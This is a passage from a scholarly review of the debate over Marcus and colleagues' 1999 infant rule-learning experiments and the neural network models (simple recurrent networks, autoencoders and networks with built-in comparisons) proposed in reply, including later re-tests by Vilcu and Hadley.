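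None of these alternatives supports an account based on transitional probabilities. Every strategy in the table that works in Experiment 3 requires the infant to judge whether two syllables that were absent from familiarisation are the same. Even an infant who listens only to "fe fe" or "fe wo" has to recognise sameness. So, if we leave aside cues such as vowel height, the experiments are good evidence that infants used *some* identity rule. They are much weaker evidence that an infant who heard "ga ti ga" had learned that the first item equals the third, the rule Marcus and colleagues give as their example.

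The experiments also leave open how much the infants learned. An algebraic rule is supposed to work for any item, but each experiment tested only four new syllables, in two fixed pairs. Although no test could cover every item, four syllables from the same synthesiser are limited evidence that the learning extends that far. Alhama and Zuidema also point out that telling two patterns apart is easier than knowing either one perfectly. A difference in listening time does not show that an infant who has just heard "wo fe" expects "wo". An approximate expectation, closer to one ending than to the other, could produce the same difference.

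### The network simulations

The article describes its simulations in one paragraph and a few notes. Marcus and colleagues report that, in a series of runs, the SRN was "unable to distinguish the inconsistent and consistent sentences".

According to Alhama and Zuidema, the simulations used two input codes, a one-hot code and one that represented each syllable by six phonetic features. The 1998 argument already explains the failure with the one-hot code.

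With a phonetic code, the new syllables share features with the old ones. Marcus and colleagues accepted that a suitably configured simple recurrent network using this code could handle Experiment 1 by learning the sequence of voiced and unvoiced consonants. They argued that it would fail in Experiments 2 and 3 because the features that varied at test had been constant during familiarisation.

The design of Experiment 2 shows why this should be so. Every training syllable was voiced, so the output unit for voicing had a target of 1 at every step, whether the network learned ABA or ABB. Suppose the network still predicts a voiced consonant for the third syllable at test. Its prediction is right for "ba po ba" and wrong for "ba po po", which favours ABA. With the other pair, it is wrong for "ko ga ko" and right for "ko ga ga", which favours ABB by the same amount. Averaged over the two pairs,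 the network's voicing errors are the same for both patterns, whichever one it was trained on. The same constant prediction also favours neither pattern in Experiment 3 if the errors on the second and third syllables are added together. The careful choice of test pairs makes the experiments a harder test for networks than the new syllables alone would have done.

The article describes the simulations much less carefully. It omits the number of hidden units, the learning rate, the amount of training, the number of runs and any error figures. A few months later, Marcus put sample files online and said that the one-hot network failed across a wide range of settings. The missing details matter little for the one-hot code, since the equations predict that failure anyway, but they matter more for the phonetic code, because a different choice of features could give the network information it can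 use.

Alhama and Zuidema note that it is also unclear how the researchers scored the network's output. Infants produce looking times, while an SRN predicts the next syllable, so a modeller has to decide how one corresponds to the other. One option is to measure the distance between the predicted pattern and the actual syllable, and to treat a larger error as equivalent to longer listening. Another is to check only whether the most active output unit stands for the right syllable. The two methods can give different results, and Marcus soon found a modified SRN that matched the infants on the first kind of measure but failed on the second.

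Zoltán Dienes, Gerry Altmann and a colleague had built that modified network before 1999 to model how people transfer knowledge from one vocabulary to another. Marcus and his colleagues dismissed it in a note to their *Science* article, saying that it needed examples of acceptable sentences in the new vocabulary, which the infants did not have. Altmann and Dienes (1999) replied in *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks* that the network did not need such examples. Marcus conceded that he and his colleagues had misunderstood the model, but he still doubted that it explained the infants' behaviour.

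In another of the article's notes, Marcus and colleagues wrote that the problem "is not with neural networks per se" but with the architectures popular at the time, which had no explicit variables. They cited a less well-known network by John Hummel and Keith Holyoak that did have variables, and thought it might form the basis of a successful model. Their stated aim was to find out what properties the right kind of network must have. This is the implementational connectionism that Marcus had hoped to revive a year earlier. Whether a network's success with the ABA task refutes the article therefore depends on whether the network has variables inside it, and people can disagree about what counts as a variable.

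### From the results to variables

The article makes three claims that are easy to run together:

1. Infants extend patterns such as ABA to new syllables.
2. The SRN does not.
3. Infants therefore have a mechanism that manipulates variables.

The first claim depends entirely on the infant data, so it loses its main support if the replications are right and seven-month-olds do not show the effect. The second claim would be unaffected, because it is about what a particular network does with particular input codes. Likewise, a network's success is not evidence of what infants do.

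The third claim, that infants manipulate variables, requires a further assumption that nothing without variables could have done what they did. If infants generalise and the SRN does not, it follows only that infants are not SRNs of that kind, trained from scratch on those inputs. In the main text, Marcus and colleagues proposed only that a system with such rules "could account for our results". That is surely true, but many other systems might account for them too. In their summary, they go further and suggest that infants can "represent, extract, and generalize abstract algebraic rules".

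The best argument for the stronger version is in a note about doubled syllables. To recognise that "ti ti" contains a repetition, a system has to store the first element and compare the second with it. Marcus and colleagues observed that these operations may look simple, but that most network models of language and cognition had no means of performing them. This was a fair description of the models of the day, but it leaves open whether a network could learn to make such comparisons, and whether infants might have a simple detector for repetition, like their detectors for edges and movement.

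A repetition detector would be a difficult case for both sides. It responds to sameness whatever the items are, so it seems to apply a rule over variables by Marcus's definition. If the third claim means no more than that, it follows almost directly from the first. But such a detector could not learn y = x + 2 or the structure of a sentence, the article's own examples of algebraic rules. If the claim is instead that infants have a general ability to form such rules, three experiments on repeated syllables are not enough to establish it.

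Alhama and Zuidema also object that the proposal describes what an infant would know after learning, but not how the infant learns it. They reconstruct the proposal as three slots, one for each position in the sequence, with a rule that relates their contents. When the infant hears "le ji le", it puts the syllables in the slots in order, and the rule for ABA requires the first and third to match. This does not explain how the infant discovers that relation in two minutes, or why it would settle on "the first equals the third" when "any three syllables" fits every training sequence equally well. An SRN, by contrast, provides a complete account of a learning process, although it may fail at the task.

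Marcus and colleagues proposed that infants have at least two learning tools, one that tracks statistics and another that manipulates variables, and doubted that the two together would be enough to learn a language. In *science article*, a post to a mailing list for child language researchers four days after the paper's publication, Marcus (1999) cautioned against concluding that seven-month-olds understand sentences or have "acquired syntax". He suspected that the rule-extracting device was not specific to language, and planned to test this with tones and pictures in infants and non-human primates.

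In *Out of the Minds of Babes*, a commentary on the experiments in the same issue of *Science*, Steven Pinker traced the idea of thought as symbol manipulation to Thomas Hobbes, for whom reason was "nothing but reckoning". He traced the idea of thought as association to David Hume, whose principles of resemblance and contiguity Pinker saw at work in connectionist networks. In his view, the mind uses both. Association explains why someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions will suspect that gorillas do too, while rules explain how the same person can accept that a whale is not a fish, even though it looks like one.

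Some defenders of associationism had suggested that people acquire rules late, through schooling or long practice. Pinker took the infant results as evidence that rule formation is "there from the start". The results, if they hold, count against schooling as the source of rules, but a seven-month-old has already heard a great deal of speech, much of it repetitive, and could have learned to notice repetition from that. Pinker was more careful about the mechanism, writing that how the brain recognises such patterns was still largely a mystery.

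Connectionists replied within months. *Do Infants Learn Grammar with Algebra or Statistics?* (Seidenberg, Elman and colleagues, 1999), published in *Science* in April 1999, consisted of three letters and a response from Marcus. Eimas, whose work on voicing was relevant to the first experiment, wrote one of the letters. The other two, one by Seidenberg and Elman and one by Negishi, presented simple recurrent networks that could tell the patterns apart.

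## Replies that kept the simple recurrent network, 1999 to 2002

Between 1999 and 2002, connectionists published five variants of Elman's simple recurrent network that they said could tell the patterns apart in new syllables. Each variant changed something Marcus had not changed, such as how the syllables were encoded, what the network had learned beforehand, the task, or whether the network kept learning during the test.

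James McClelland and David Plaut built no model of their own, but in May 1999 they explained why such changes might work. They agreed with Marcus that a network can carry over learning from one item to another only if the two activate some of the same units, but those units can be in the hidden layer. "Ga" and "wo" can have separate input units and still produce similar patterns in the hidden layer if earlier learning has adjusted the weights from both. McClelland and Plaut thought that critics of networks, including the philosopher Hilary Putnam, had overlooked this when they assumed that a network can only find correlations among its inputs.

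The argument is sound, but it depends on the earlier learning. In Marcus's network the weights from "wo" still had their random starting values, whereas a seven-month-old has probably heard many syllables like "wo". But experience alone is not enough, since Marcus's 1998 networks still failed after an earlier task that had used the missing units. The experience has to make new syllables resemble old ones in a way relevant to the pattern, and McClelland and Plaut could only suggest how this might happen.

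### Cues in the sound

Their simplest suggestion was that the syllables differed in ways that Marcus's phonetic features left out, such as loudness. If "ga" was louder than "ti" and "wo" was louder than "fe", an infant could learn the order loud, soft, loud without noticing that a syllable was repeated. The volumes would not have to match, because an infant who judged each sound relative to its neighbours would hear "very loud, loud, loud" and "medium, soft, soft" as the same contour.

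Marcus replied that the test syllables in each pair of the third experiment differed by less than one decibel, which infants were unlikely to notice. He also ran a follow-up in which the second syllable of each test sentence differed from the others in pitch and by about 2.5 decibels in loudness, so that a learned contour would no longer help. Five of six infants still listened longer to the inconsistent sentences. At least five of six would do so by chance alone about 11% of the time, so the follow-up adds little. The decibel measurement is the better argument, but it covers only loudness, and McClelland and Plaut had also mentioned the resonant frequencies of the vowels, which vary with tongue height.

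Michiro Negishi's network used a similar scheme. It coded each syllable as two numbers, one for the height of the vowel and one for the place in the mouth where the speaker forms the consonant. Unlike voicing in the later experiments, these numbers varied during training, so a network could learn to expect a rise followed by a fall and apply this pattern to new vowels. That would explain why Negishi's network made larger errors on the inconsistent items.

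Marcus did not dispute the result, but argued that Negishi had built variables into the network. He had already argued that a single unit whose activation stands for a whole number acts as a variable, and Negishi's network used two such units for each syllable. Alhama and Zuidema find this unconvincing for a simple recurrent network, because the hidden layer distorts the values and mixes them with the context, so the network does not simply copy them. Their objection may not apply to Negishi's network. Vilcu (2005), in *Classicism vs. Eliminative Connectionism*, a doctoral thesis that re-tested several of the networks, describes it as lacking the usual hidden and context layers.

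The charge is also doubtful for a simpler reason. A variable in Marcus's sense can hold any syllable, but these two numbers would give "de" and "le" almost the same code, because speakers form "d" and "l" in the same part of the mouth. The network could pass the infants' test by comparing two properties of the sound, but it could not learn the general rule that the third syllable is the same as the first.

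### Finding the words

Morten Christiansen and Suzanne Curtin kept a phonetic code but changed how they used the network's output. They reused a model that Christiansen and two colleagues had published in 1998 to explain how infants find words in continuous speech. The network receives one speech sound at a time, with extra input units for stress and for the end of an utterance. It predicts the next sound and whether the utterance is about to end.

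The end of an utterance is also the end of a word, so a network that learns which sounds tend to come just before an utterance ends will partly activate its end-of-utterance output at the ends of words mid-utterance. The modellers count any above-average activation of that output as a guess that a word has ended. The 1998 model was trained on 8,181 utterances that adults had spoken to young infants.

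Christiansen and Curtin gave the model the AAB or ABB sentences from the third infant experiment, then the test sentences. In their letter, printed alongside *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’*, they reported that a statistical procedure could separate the hidden-layer patterns for consistent sentences from those for inconsistent ones. The network was also better at finding the words, which here were single syllables, in the inconsistent sentences (80%) than in the consistent ones (75%). Christiansen and Curtin proposed that the infants listened longer to the inconsistent sentences because the words in them stood out more clearly.

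Marcus's answer to the first result is decisive. The 12 test items were only four sentences, each repeated three times. The hidden layer had 80 units, so the procedure was dividing four points in a space of 80 dimensions. Even in three dimensions, a flat surface can divide four points into any two pairs, as long as the points don't all lie in one plane. With 80 dimensions, success was almost certain whether or not the network had learned the pattern.

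Christiansen and Curtin had tried to guard against this by randomly swapping items between the groups, after which the procedure failed. But the swaps put copies of the same sentence, such as "ba ba po", in different groups, so the procedure had to separate identical sentences. Marcus suggested that they should instead have checked whether it could separate sentences beginning with "ba" from those beginning with "ko". If it could, its success in separating AAB from ABB would not be special.

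He objected that the second result was a small difference of five percentage points, that nobody had tested its significance or repeated it, and that the simulation left out the quarter-second pauses between syllables. Because of those pauses, the infants did not need to search for word boundaries.

Christiansen, Conway and Curtin later answered the statistical complaint in *Multiple-Cue Integration in Language Acquisition*. They trained 16 networks and used a revised phonetic code. In the inconsistent sentences, 49.6% of the words the networks picked out were real words, compared with 39.4% in the consistent ones. The difference was significant at the 5% level. The researchers suggested that interference occurs in consistent sentences because their pattern resembles that of the training sentences but their sounds do not.

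They also used the pauses to test the theory. When they marked a full boundary after every syllable, as if the pauses inside a sentence were as long as the pauses between sentences, the difference disappeared. They then played the original recordings from the third experiment to 16 students, who judged whether new sequences were similar to what they had heard. The students were right on 8.8 of 12 items on average, where guessing would give 6. Another 16 students heard versions with one-second pauses after every syllable and averaged 5.8.

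Christiansen and colleagues took this as support for their model, since an abstract rule should not depend on the length of a pause. But equal pauses remove the pattern, because they no longer mark where sentences begin and end. AAB sentences become "le le di wi wi je" and ABB sentences become "le di di wi je je". Both sound like alternating doubled and single syllables, and only the beginning and end of the recording show which kind it is, so a listener looking for an explicit rule would fail too. The new simulations also left out the quarter-second pauses, so Marcus's objection to the task, which Alhama and Zuidema share, still applies.

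### Learning during the test

Altmann and Dienes gave their network a one-hot code. Marcus's equations predict that a network with such a code will fail, but they describe a network that has stopped learning by the time of the test, and Altmann and Dienes's network continued to learn during the test.

They also added an "encoding" layer between the input and hidden layers. The procedure had four steps:

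1. During training, all the trainable weights change as the network learns to predict the next syllable in ABA or ABB sentences.
2. Before the test, the modellers freeze the weights that lead into the hidden layer, from both the encoding layer and the context units.
3. The network receives each test sentence in new syllables, with ten rounds of learning. Only the weights into the encoding layer and out of the hidden layer can still change.
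4. The modellers measure how close its predictions come to the syllables that actually follow.

Suppose the network has learned that "ga" and "ti" lead to "ga". The frozen weights store this in terms of the patterns that "ga" and "ti" produce in the encoding layer. If the network now learns to give "wo" the pattern for "ga" and "fe" the pattern for "ti", the frozen weights also work for "wo fe wo". This mapping does not fit "wo fe fe", so the network learns that sentence more slowly. Marcus later called this a "savings" effect, the term psychologists use when earlier learning speeds up new learning. He pointed out that the network cannot complete a new sentence correctly on its first attempt.

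In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, Altmann and Dienes reported training eight networks on ABA sentences and eight on ABB sentences, all taken from the infant experiments. The networks' predictions correlated better with the actual syllables in sentences that followed the training pattern than in sentences that didn't (F(1,15) = 20.8), and the distance between prediction and syllable was also smaller (F(1,15) = 23.1). F compares the difference between the two kinds of sentence with the variation among the networks, and chance would produce values this large less than once in 2,000 experiments. Altmann and Dienes added that an earlier version of the model had classified strings from a more complex grammar about as well as adults did.

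The first of Marcus's three reasons for doubting the model was that its success depended on how it was measured. If one looks only at the most active output unit, the network switches back and forth between ABA and ABB. This is a weak objection to the model as an account of the infants, because they showed only that they could tell the patterns apart. Vilcu, who is otherwise critical of the model, also thought the objection was exaggerated.

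The second was that something outside the network has to repeat each sentence and switch off learning in one set of weights but not another. Altmann and Dienes froze the weights because networks that learn new material tend to overwrite the old, a problem known as catastrophic interference. Some theorists believe that the brain avoids this by dividing the work between the hippocampus, which learns quickly, and the neocortex, which learns slowly. But nothing in the model can detect the start of the test. Alhama and Zuidema point out that there is no reason in advance to treat the test syllables as a separate domain, and that it is unclear when the freezing should happen or which weights it should affect.

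Marcus's third and most important reason was his suspicion that the network had learned a translation from new words to old ones rather than a rule. To distinguish the two, he trained it on the 16 ABA sentences from the first infant experiment and then gave it "wo fe wo" on the first two test trials, long enough for it to match "wo" with a word like "ga" and "fe" with a word like "ti". Next he gave it either "fe wo fe" or "fe wo wo". A learner with the ABA rule should find "fe wo wo" surprising. But the network's predictions were worse for "fe wo fe", presumably because it had learned to predict "wo" in third place.

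In May 1999 Marcus said that what infants would do was an open question. In his later chapter, he reports that he and Shoba Bandi Rao tested infants, who listened longer to "fe wo wo", as the rule predicts. He gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. The simulation still shows that a network can pass the original test having learned something quite different from "the first item equals the third". Vilcu and Robert Hadley later failed to reproduce even the original success.

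In 2002, Altmann tried to get the result without freezing any weights. He reasoned that a network with enough earlier experience would already have a well-filled space of internal patterns, and that new items would fit in among the old ones without displacing them. He trained 16 networks on 10,000 short sentences, such as "woman eat sandwich", made from the 29 words of Elman's 1990 simulation. Then he trained half of the networks on ABA and half on ABB. The English words, the training syllables and the test syllables all had separate input units. All the weights could change during the test, and the networks' predictions again correlated better with the consistent sentences.

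Some of the English sentences had an ABA pattern, such as "cat chase cat". Altmann removed these and got the same result. Vilcu reproduced Altmann's finding but noticed that other repetitions remained across sentence boundaries. "Man see car" followed by "car break" contains "see car car", which is ABB. ABA and ABB sequences made up about 10% of the material. When Vilcu removed them, the networks no longer distinguished ABA from ABB, and they also failed after earlier training on a different grammar.

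This is evidence against Altmann's explanation, since a well-filled internal space should have been enough whatever the sentences were. It fits better with the idea that the networks needed practice with repetition. The model may therefore have succeeded for a more interesting reason than the one it was built to test, because infants also get such practice when people repeat words to them.

### Training on sameness

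Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman gave their network that practice directly. They objected, as Elman had in 1998, that Marcus's network lacked the infants' earlier experience. Elman also thought the infants might have compared only the last two syllables.

Their network had 12 input units for the phonetic features of a consonant and a vowel, 10 hidden units, and 2 output units. In the first phase it received a stream of 50,000 syllables drawn from a set of 120, and learned to turn its first output on when a syllable matched the one before. In the second phase it received 16 ABA and 16 ABB sentences, and learned to give 0 on the second output for ABA and 1 for ABB. The modellers changed the weights only after the last syllable of each sentence.

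The test used four sentences made of syllables that the network had met in the first phase but not in the second:

| Test sentence | Pattern | Output | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ba po ba | ABA | 0.004 | 0 |
| ko ga ko | ABA | 0.008 | 0 |
| ba po po | ABB | 0.853 | 1 |
| ko ga ga | ABB | 0.622 | 1 |

All four outputs are on the correct side of one half, although the last is not far above it. The network did generalise, but it learned most of what it needed in the first phase. In the first task, the correct answer at the end of a sentence is 1 for ABB, because the last syllable repeats the one before, and 0 for ABA. The second task has the same correct answers at that point, which is the only time the second phase changes any weights. The network therefore only had to connect a new output to hidden units that already responded to repetition.

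The procedure also differs from the infants' experience. Each infant heard one pattern, unlabelled, whereas the network received both, with the correct label for every sentence. Seidenberg and Elman wanted to show that this information would be enough to explain the behaviour, and said that they were not modelling exactly how babies acquire it.

In *Generalization In Simple Recurrent Networks* (2001), Vilcu and Hadley examined how reliable Elman's result was. Elman had reported the outputs of a single network, and a network's success can depend on its random starting weights. Vilcu and Hadley did not have his exact data, but they used the same phonetic features and the same two phases, and trained at least 64 networks with each set of syllables. They counted a network as successful if all four outputs were within 0.3 of their targets. Elman's network would have failed because one of its outputs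 was 0.622, so they added a looser standard that allowed one of the four outputs to miss by up to 0.45.

| Codes for the syllables | Networks | Successful | Successful by the looser standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phonetic features, close to Elman's | 64 | 23% | 36% |
| Codes made by hand, with training and test syllables more alike | 64 | 63% | 66% |
| Codes with no overlap | 128 | 6% | 11% |

The figures in the first two rows overstate the networks' success, because they come from the best of many combinations of learning rate, hidden-layer size and other settings. With the hand-made codes and Elman's ten hidden units, for instance, only 30% of networks succeeded by the stricter standard.

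Vilcu and Hadley compared the results with a chance rate of 0.8%, and concluded that even the networks with non-overlapping codes showed a slight tendency to respond meaningfully. But that rate assumes that a guessing network's outputs would be spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas training pushes them towards one end or the other. A network that put each sentence at a random end would get all four test sentences right one time in 16, or 6.25%, which is the success rate they found with those codes. When they increased the test to 30 sentences, none of the 128 networks succeeded. The results with non-overlapping codes are therefore no evidence against Marcus's argument. The 23% success rate with phonetic features is still well above 6.25%, so some of those networks had learned something useful.

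Their standard is also stricter than the one for infants, who only had to listen longer on average to one kind of sentence. A network with outputs of 0.4 for ABA and 0.6 for ABB would fail by either standard, though it distinguishes the patterns perfectly. The low success rates are good evidence that Elman's clear result was unusual, but the other networks may still have distinguished the patterns to some degree.

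Vilcu and Hadley then tested ABCA against ABCB, and ABCDA against ABCDB. None of the 64 networks succeeded. They concluded that the network could learn only the simplest grammars. A more specific explanation is that the first phase of training taught the network to notice when a syllable matches the one before it, which doesn't help with these longer patterns because their repeated syllables are never next to each other.

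Vilcu's thesis also includes an analysis of the hidden layer in one of the networks. The largest differences between its patterns of activity corresponded to which vowel had come last, and the next largest to which consonant. The difference between ABA and ABB appeared only in smaller variations, and even there about a quarter of the training sentences overlapped. This network mainly represented particular sounds, and only weakly represented the relation between them.

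### The dispute over the hidden rule

Marcus himself objected to the source of the correct answers used to train the model. An SRN that predicts the next syllable needs no teacher, but in the new model something had to compare every pair of neighbouring syllables and supply a 1 or a 0. Marcus said this teacher followed a rule over variables, "if x = y then output 1 else output 0", for all syllables x and y. He wrote that Seidenberg and Elman had "simply hidden" the rule rather than eliminated it.

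Seidenberg and Elman replied in *Networks are not ‘hidden rules’* that getting correct answers from a teacher does not turn a network's knowledge into a rule. Sorting sequences into two groups is a task, they argued, and the dispute is about how a learner performs it. A rule ignores the particular sounds, while their network relied on similarities between them. They also accused Marcus of changing the idea of a rule to fit whatever networks did, whereas Pinker and Prince had earlier said that successful networks would turn out to implement rules.

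Marcus answered that he had never called every network a rule. He agreed that "the neural network part" of their system did not implement one, but he argued that the teacher did and that the teacher was part of the system, so the system as a whole contained a rule. He added that his definition of a rule had not changed since the infant paper.

Seidenberg and Elman have the stronger argument on the narrow point, because the network classified "ba po po" using its own weights, with no teacher present. Alhama and Zuidema agree that a rule in the training signal does not put a symbolic operation in the network. But Marcus was right that the model leaves out the hardest part of the explanation. An infant at home receives no signal indicating whether two syllables match. If the infant's brain produces that signal, it can already recognise sameness, and the model was supposed to explain where that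 ability comes from. Vilcu makes a similar complaint and adds that the second phase also depends on a teacher.

McClelland and Plaut were willing to accept that infants begin with a signal for sameness, and suggested that the perceptual system might simply register whether a sound is the same as the ones around it. The infant experiments already depend on something like this, because infants could not prefer new sounds if they did not notice repetition. An AAB sentence would then reach the learner as "same, different" and an ABB sentence as "different, same". Counting which order is more common would be enough to tell them apart, even in new syllables. A learner that looks for rules would also need to detect sameness to discover that two positions match. McClelland and Plaut therefore concluded that the experiments could not show whether infants use rules or statistics.

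Marcus replied that a device that can compare any two syllables already applies a rule, and that "relocating a rule is not tantamount to eliminating it". He also objected to using the word "statistics" so broadly. If every sentence in a language consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase, one can call this a rule of grammar or say that verb phrases follow noun phrases with a probability of 100%. A theory of statistical learning that includes both descriptions excludes nothing, and he doubted that anyone could prove it false. He had argued against a narrower theory, in which infants track how often particular words follow one another.

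He also repeated that he was asking which kinds of network could do the task, not whether any could. No experiment could test connectionism as a whole, because it includes networks with rules and networks without them. But an experiment could count against a particular class of models, and he thought it "unduly pessimistic" to say that his experiments could not.

McClelland and Plaut's conclusion seems right based on the infant experiments alone, because a rule about matching positions and a count of "same" and "different" make identical predictions for AAB and ABB. But their proposal also includes much of what Marcus argued for. A mechanism that detects sameness in any syllables counts as a rule by his definition, and whether it is innate matters more than what it is called.

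McClelland and Plaut suggested that infants might learn to recognise sameness. Marcus replied that this was logically possible but that nobody had worked out how. That was a fair description of the models at the time. Seidenberg and Elman's network had learned to recognise sameness, but only because it was given the right answer for each of 50,000 syllables. Marcus also argued that at least one learning mechanism must be innate or no learning could begin. This is true but does not help his case, because the innate mechanism could be an ordinary statistical one.

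## Other network designs and The Algebraic Mind, 1999 to 2006

In 1999 and 2000, other modellers published five models that used different designs from Elman's recurrent network. Thomas Shultz's network and a related one by Sylvain Sirois and colleagues had no part that compared one syllable with another, so any sensitivity to repetition had to come from training. The models of Shastri and Chang, of Gasser and Colunga, and of Dominey and Ramus had such a part built in. Marcus responded in his 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, arguing that the successful networks worked because they contained variables.

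### Syllables as numbers

*Rule learning by Habituation can be Simulated in Neural Networks* (Shultz, 1999) describes an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It receives all three syllables of a sequence at once, with one input unit and one output unit for each position. Each syllable is coded as a single number. "Ga", "li", "ni" and "ta" are 1, 3, 5 and 7, while "ti", "na", "gi" and "la" are 2, 4, 6 and 8, so "ga ti ga" becomes 1 2 1. The test syllables lie between these values, with "wo" at 2.5, "fe" at 3.5, "de" at 5.5 and "ko" at 6.5.

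Copying three numbers would be trivial if each input had a connection of weight 1 to its own output. Shultz therefore fixed those direct connections at 0, so that all signals from the inputs had to pass through hidden units. His training method, cascade-correlation, starts with no hidden units and adds them one at a time. At each step it tries several candidates and keeps the one whose activity is most closely related to the remaining error.

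Shultz used the network's error to represent looking time because error measures how much the network still has to learn about a sentence. For the first infant experiment, 32 networks had a mean error of 0.65 on consistent sentences and 1.58 on inconsistent ones. For the third experiment, the means were 0.57 and 1.49. During training, the error fell quickly at first and then more slowly, as infants' attention usually does.

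The numbers in this model were arbitrary, so Shultz and the linguist Alan Bale replaced them with sonority, which is roughly how vowel-like a sound is. On their scale "a" is 6, "o" is 5, "w" and "l" are −1, "g" is −5 and "t" is −6. Each syllable was coded as two numbers, one for its consonant and one for its vowel. *Infant Familiarization to Artificial Sentences* reported larger errors on the inconsistent sentences than on the consistent ones in all three experiments: 14.5 against 8.2, 15.8 against 13.1, and 15.3 against 12.9.

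They also looked at how the trained networks did it. The two outputs for the repeated syllable had almost the same incoming weights, so after ABA training the first and third outputs are always nearly equal. Suppose, for simplicity, that they are exactly equal and that each syllable is one number. If the first syllable is $a$ and the third is $b$, the best the network can do is to put their average in both places. Its squared error is then at least

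$$\left(a-\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2+\left(b-\frac{a+b}{2}\right)^2=\frac{(a-b)^2}{2}$$

"Wo fe wo" has the same number in both places, so the network can reproduce it perfectly. "Wo fe fe" has 2.5 and 3.5, which gives an error of at least 0.5. That minimum would be 24.5 for syllables coded as 1 and 8, and 0.005 for syllables coded as 1 and 1.1. The error depends on how far apart the two codes are, whereas an identity rule depends only on whether the syllables are the same.

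The published results fit this account. On the sonority scale, the squared distance between the two syllables of a test pair averages 5 in the first experiment and 2 in the second. The gap between inconsistent and consistent errors was also larger in the first experiment, at 6.3 compared with 2.7, a similar ratio.

Coding by sonority also discards a lot of information. Because "b", "d" and "g" are all −5, the network receives the same six numbers for "ba ga ba" and "ba ga ga". It receives "le we le", one of the infants' training sentences, as the same syllable repeated three times. A system with explicit rules would fail on this input too, so the problem is the code. Still, a network that receives this code cannot learn a rule that holds for every syllable.

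Shultz and Bale counted it as a strength that about 7% of their networks preferred the "wrong" sentences, since 2 of the 48 infants did too. This is weak evidence. In the first model, Shultz had loosened the training standard until such reversals appeared. A network could stop learning when each output was within 1.0 of its target, which is the whole distance between "ga" and "ti". An infant may also look longer at the wrong sentence just because it is tired or distracted.

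Sirois, David Buckingham and Shultz used a simpler network, an auto-associator, in which every unit connects to every other. As Alhama and Zuidema describe it, each syllable in a sequence goes to its own group of units, and the activity from earlier syllables fades as later ones arrive. Training strengthens the connections between units whose activity is correlated, until the network can reproduce the sequence. After training, the network needed more presentations to learn the inconsistent test sentences than the consistent ones.

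In *Neural Network Simulation of Infant Familiarization to Artificial Sentences*, Shultz and Bale (2001) considered this a particularly natural equivalent of looking time. They also noted that a network without hidden units can probably learn only patterns that a single weighted sum can separate. Alhama and Zuidema add that the network has a fixed number of positions, so a modeller would have to redesign it to handle a mix of three- and four-syllable sequences. Elman's network can take sequences of any length.

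### Networks with a built-in comparison

Lokendra Shastri and a colleague, Chang, wanted to show how a brain might carry out the kind of rule Marcus had proposed, not to refute him. To represent "le di le", a network has to record that "le" is in the first and third positions and "di" is in the second. One solution is a separate unit for every combination, such as "le in third place", but then a new syllable has no units of its own. Shastri and Chang instead used timing, which lets any syllable occupy any position. Units switch on and off in a rhythm, and those that fire at the same moment are linked. The units for the sounds of "le" fire in step with the units for "first" and "third", while those for "di" fire at a different moment, in step with the unit for "second".

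The network learned from a correct answer that listed every position in which the current syllable occurs. After ABA training, the weights to the first- and third-position units were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.9993. In the simulation of the first experiment, the error was 3.4 times as large for inconsistent sentences as for consistent ones. However, the training gave the network information that an infant does not have. When the first "le" of "le di le" arrives, the correct answer already includes the third position, although the third syllable has not yet occurred. Alhama and Zuidema call this feedback unrealistic, as do Shultz and Bale.

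Marcus pointed out that synchrony also has a limit, since a network can probably keep fewer than ten rhythms apart at once. That is plenty for ABA, which needs two, but far too few for the millions of facts in long-term memory about who did what to whom.

Michael Gasser and Eliana Colunga's network, PLAYPEN, contains units that respond to the sameness or difference between two positions. Every ABA sentence activates the unit for "first and third the same" and the units for "first and second different" and "second and third different". Learning strengthens the connections among units that are active together, so "wo fe wo" later activates a set of units that support one another, while "wo fe fe" does not. Gasser and Colunga trained ten networks on each pattern, and the relation units were more active for consistent sentences. McClelland and Plaut had proposed much the same idea in words, suggesting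 that infants might count "same" and "different" rather than syllables. PLAYPEN shows that this idea works when the network is given units that detect sameness and difference.

Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus made the most informative comparison, because they tested one network with and without a part for detecting repetition. In the version without this part, the connections among the hidden units were random and fixed, and only the connections to the output changed during training. This version did not reproduce the infants' results.

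The second version added a short-term memory for the last five syllables and a detector that compared each new syllable with them. Every ABA sentence then becomes "new, new, same as two back", and every ABB sentence becomes "new, new, same as one back", whatever the syllables are. This network responded faster to consistent sentences, which Dominey and Ramus took to predict shorter looking times. They concluded that "learning cannot be reduced to the discovery of statistical regularities on the surface", a line Marcus later quoted with approval.

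The comparison is good evidence that the detector made the difference in this network, but weaker evidence that other networks need one. The plain version could not adjust its internal connections, so it had less opportunity to discover repetition than Elman's network or Shultz's. Alhama and Zuidema also object that the detector amounts to a strong claim about infants, who would need a mechanism that constantly searches recent memory for repeats.

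### Testing the networks on other sounds

All these models had passed a test with the infants' few syllables. Marius Vilcu and Robert Hadley, who had already re-tested Elman's model, asked whether two of the others would pass with different syllables. In *Two Apparent “Counterexamples” To Marcus* (2003), which they expanded for a journal in 2005, they first repeated Shultz and Bale's simulations with twice as many networks. They then changed one consonant in one test sentence, for example turning "wo fe fe" into "vo fe fe". Finally, they used numbers beyond the ends of the sonority scale.

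| Test sentences | Experiment | Error on consistent | Error on inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 8.32 | 16.12 |
| Original | 2 | 13.92 | 14.33 |
| Original | 3 | 13.63 | 15.05 |
| One consonant changed | 1 | 8.83 | 8.46 |
| One consonant changed | 2 | 14.56 | 13.83 |
| One consonant changed | 3 | 14.71 | 14.57 |
| Outside the scale | 1 | 97.29 | 89.83 |
| Outside the scale | 2 | 136.89 | 122.83 |
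| Outside the scale | 3 | 144.82 | 129.09 |

The networks reproduced the original result, though only barely in the second experiment. With one consonant changed, the preference disappeared or slightly reversed, and outside the scale it reversed every time. The networks also could not distinguish ABCA from ABCB. Vilcu and Hadley concluded that they recognised numerical shapes and had not learned a grammar.

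Shultz, Thivierge and Titone (2005), in *Generalization in a Model of Infant Sensitivity to Syntactic Variation*, replied that Vilcu and Hadley's consonant test was unfair because it compared "wo fe wo" with "vo fe fe", which differ in their sounds as well as their pattern. When Shultz and his colleagues used "vo" in both sentences, the networks again made clearly larger errors on inconsistent sentences.

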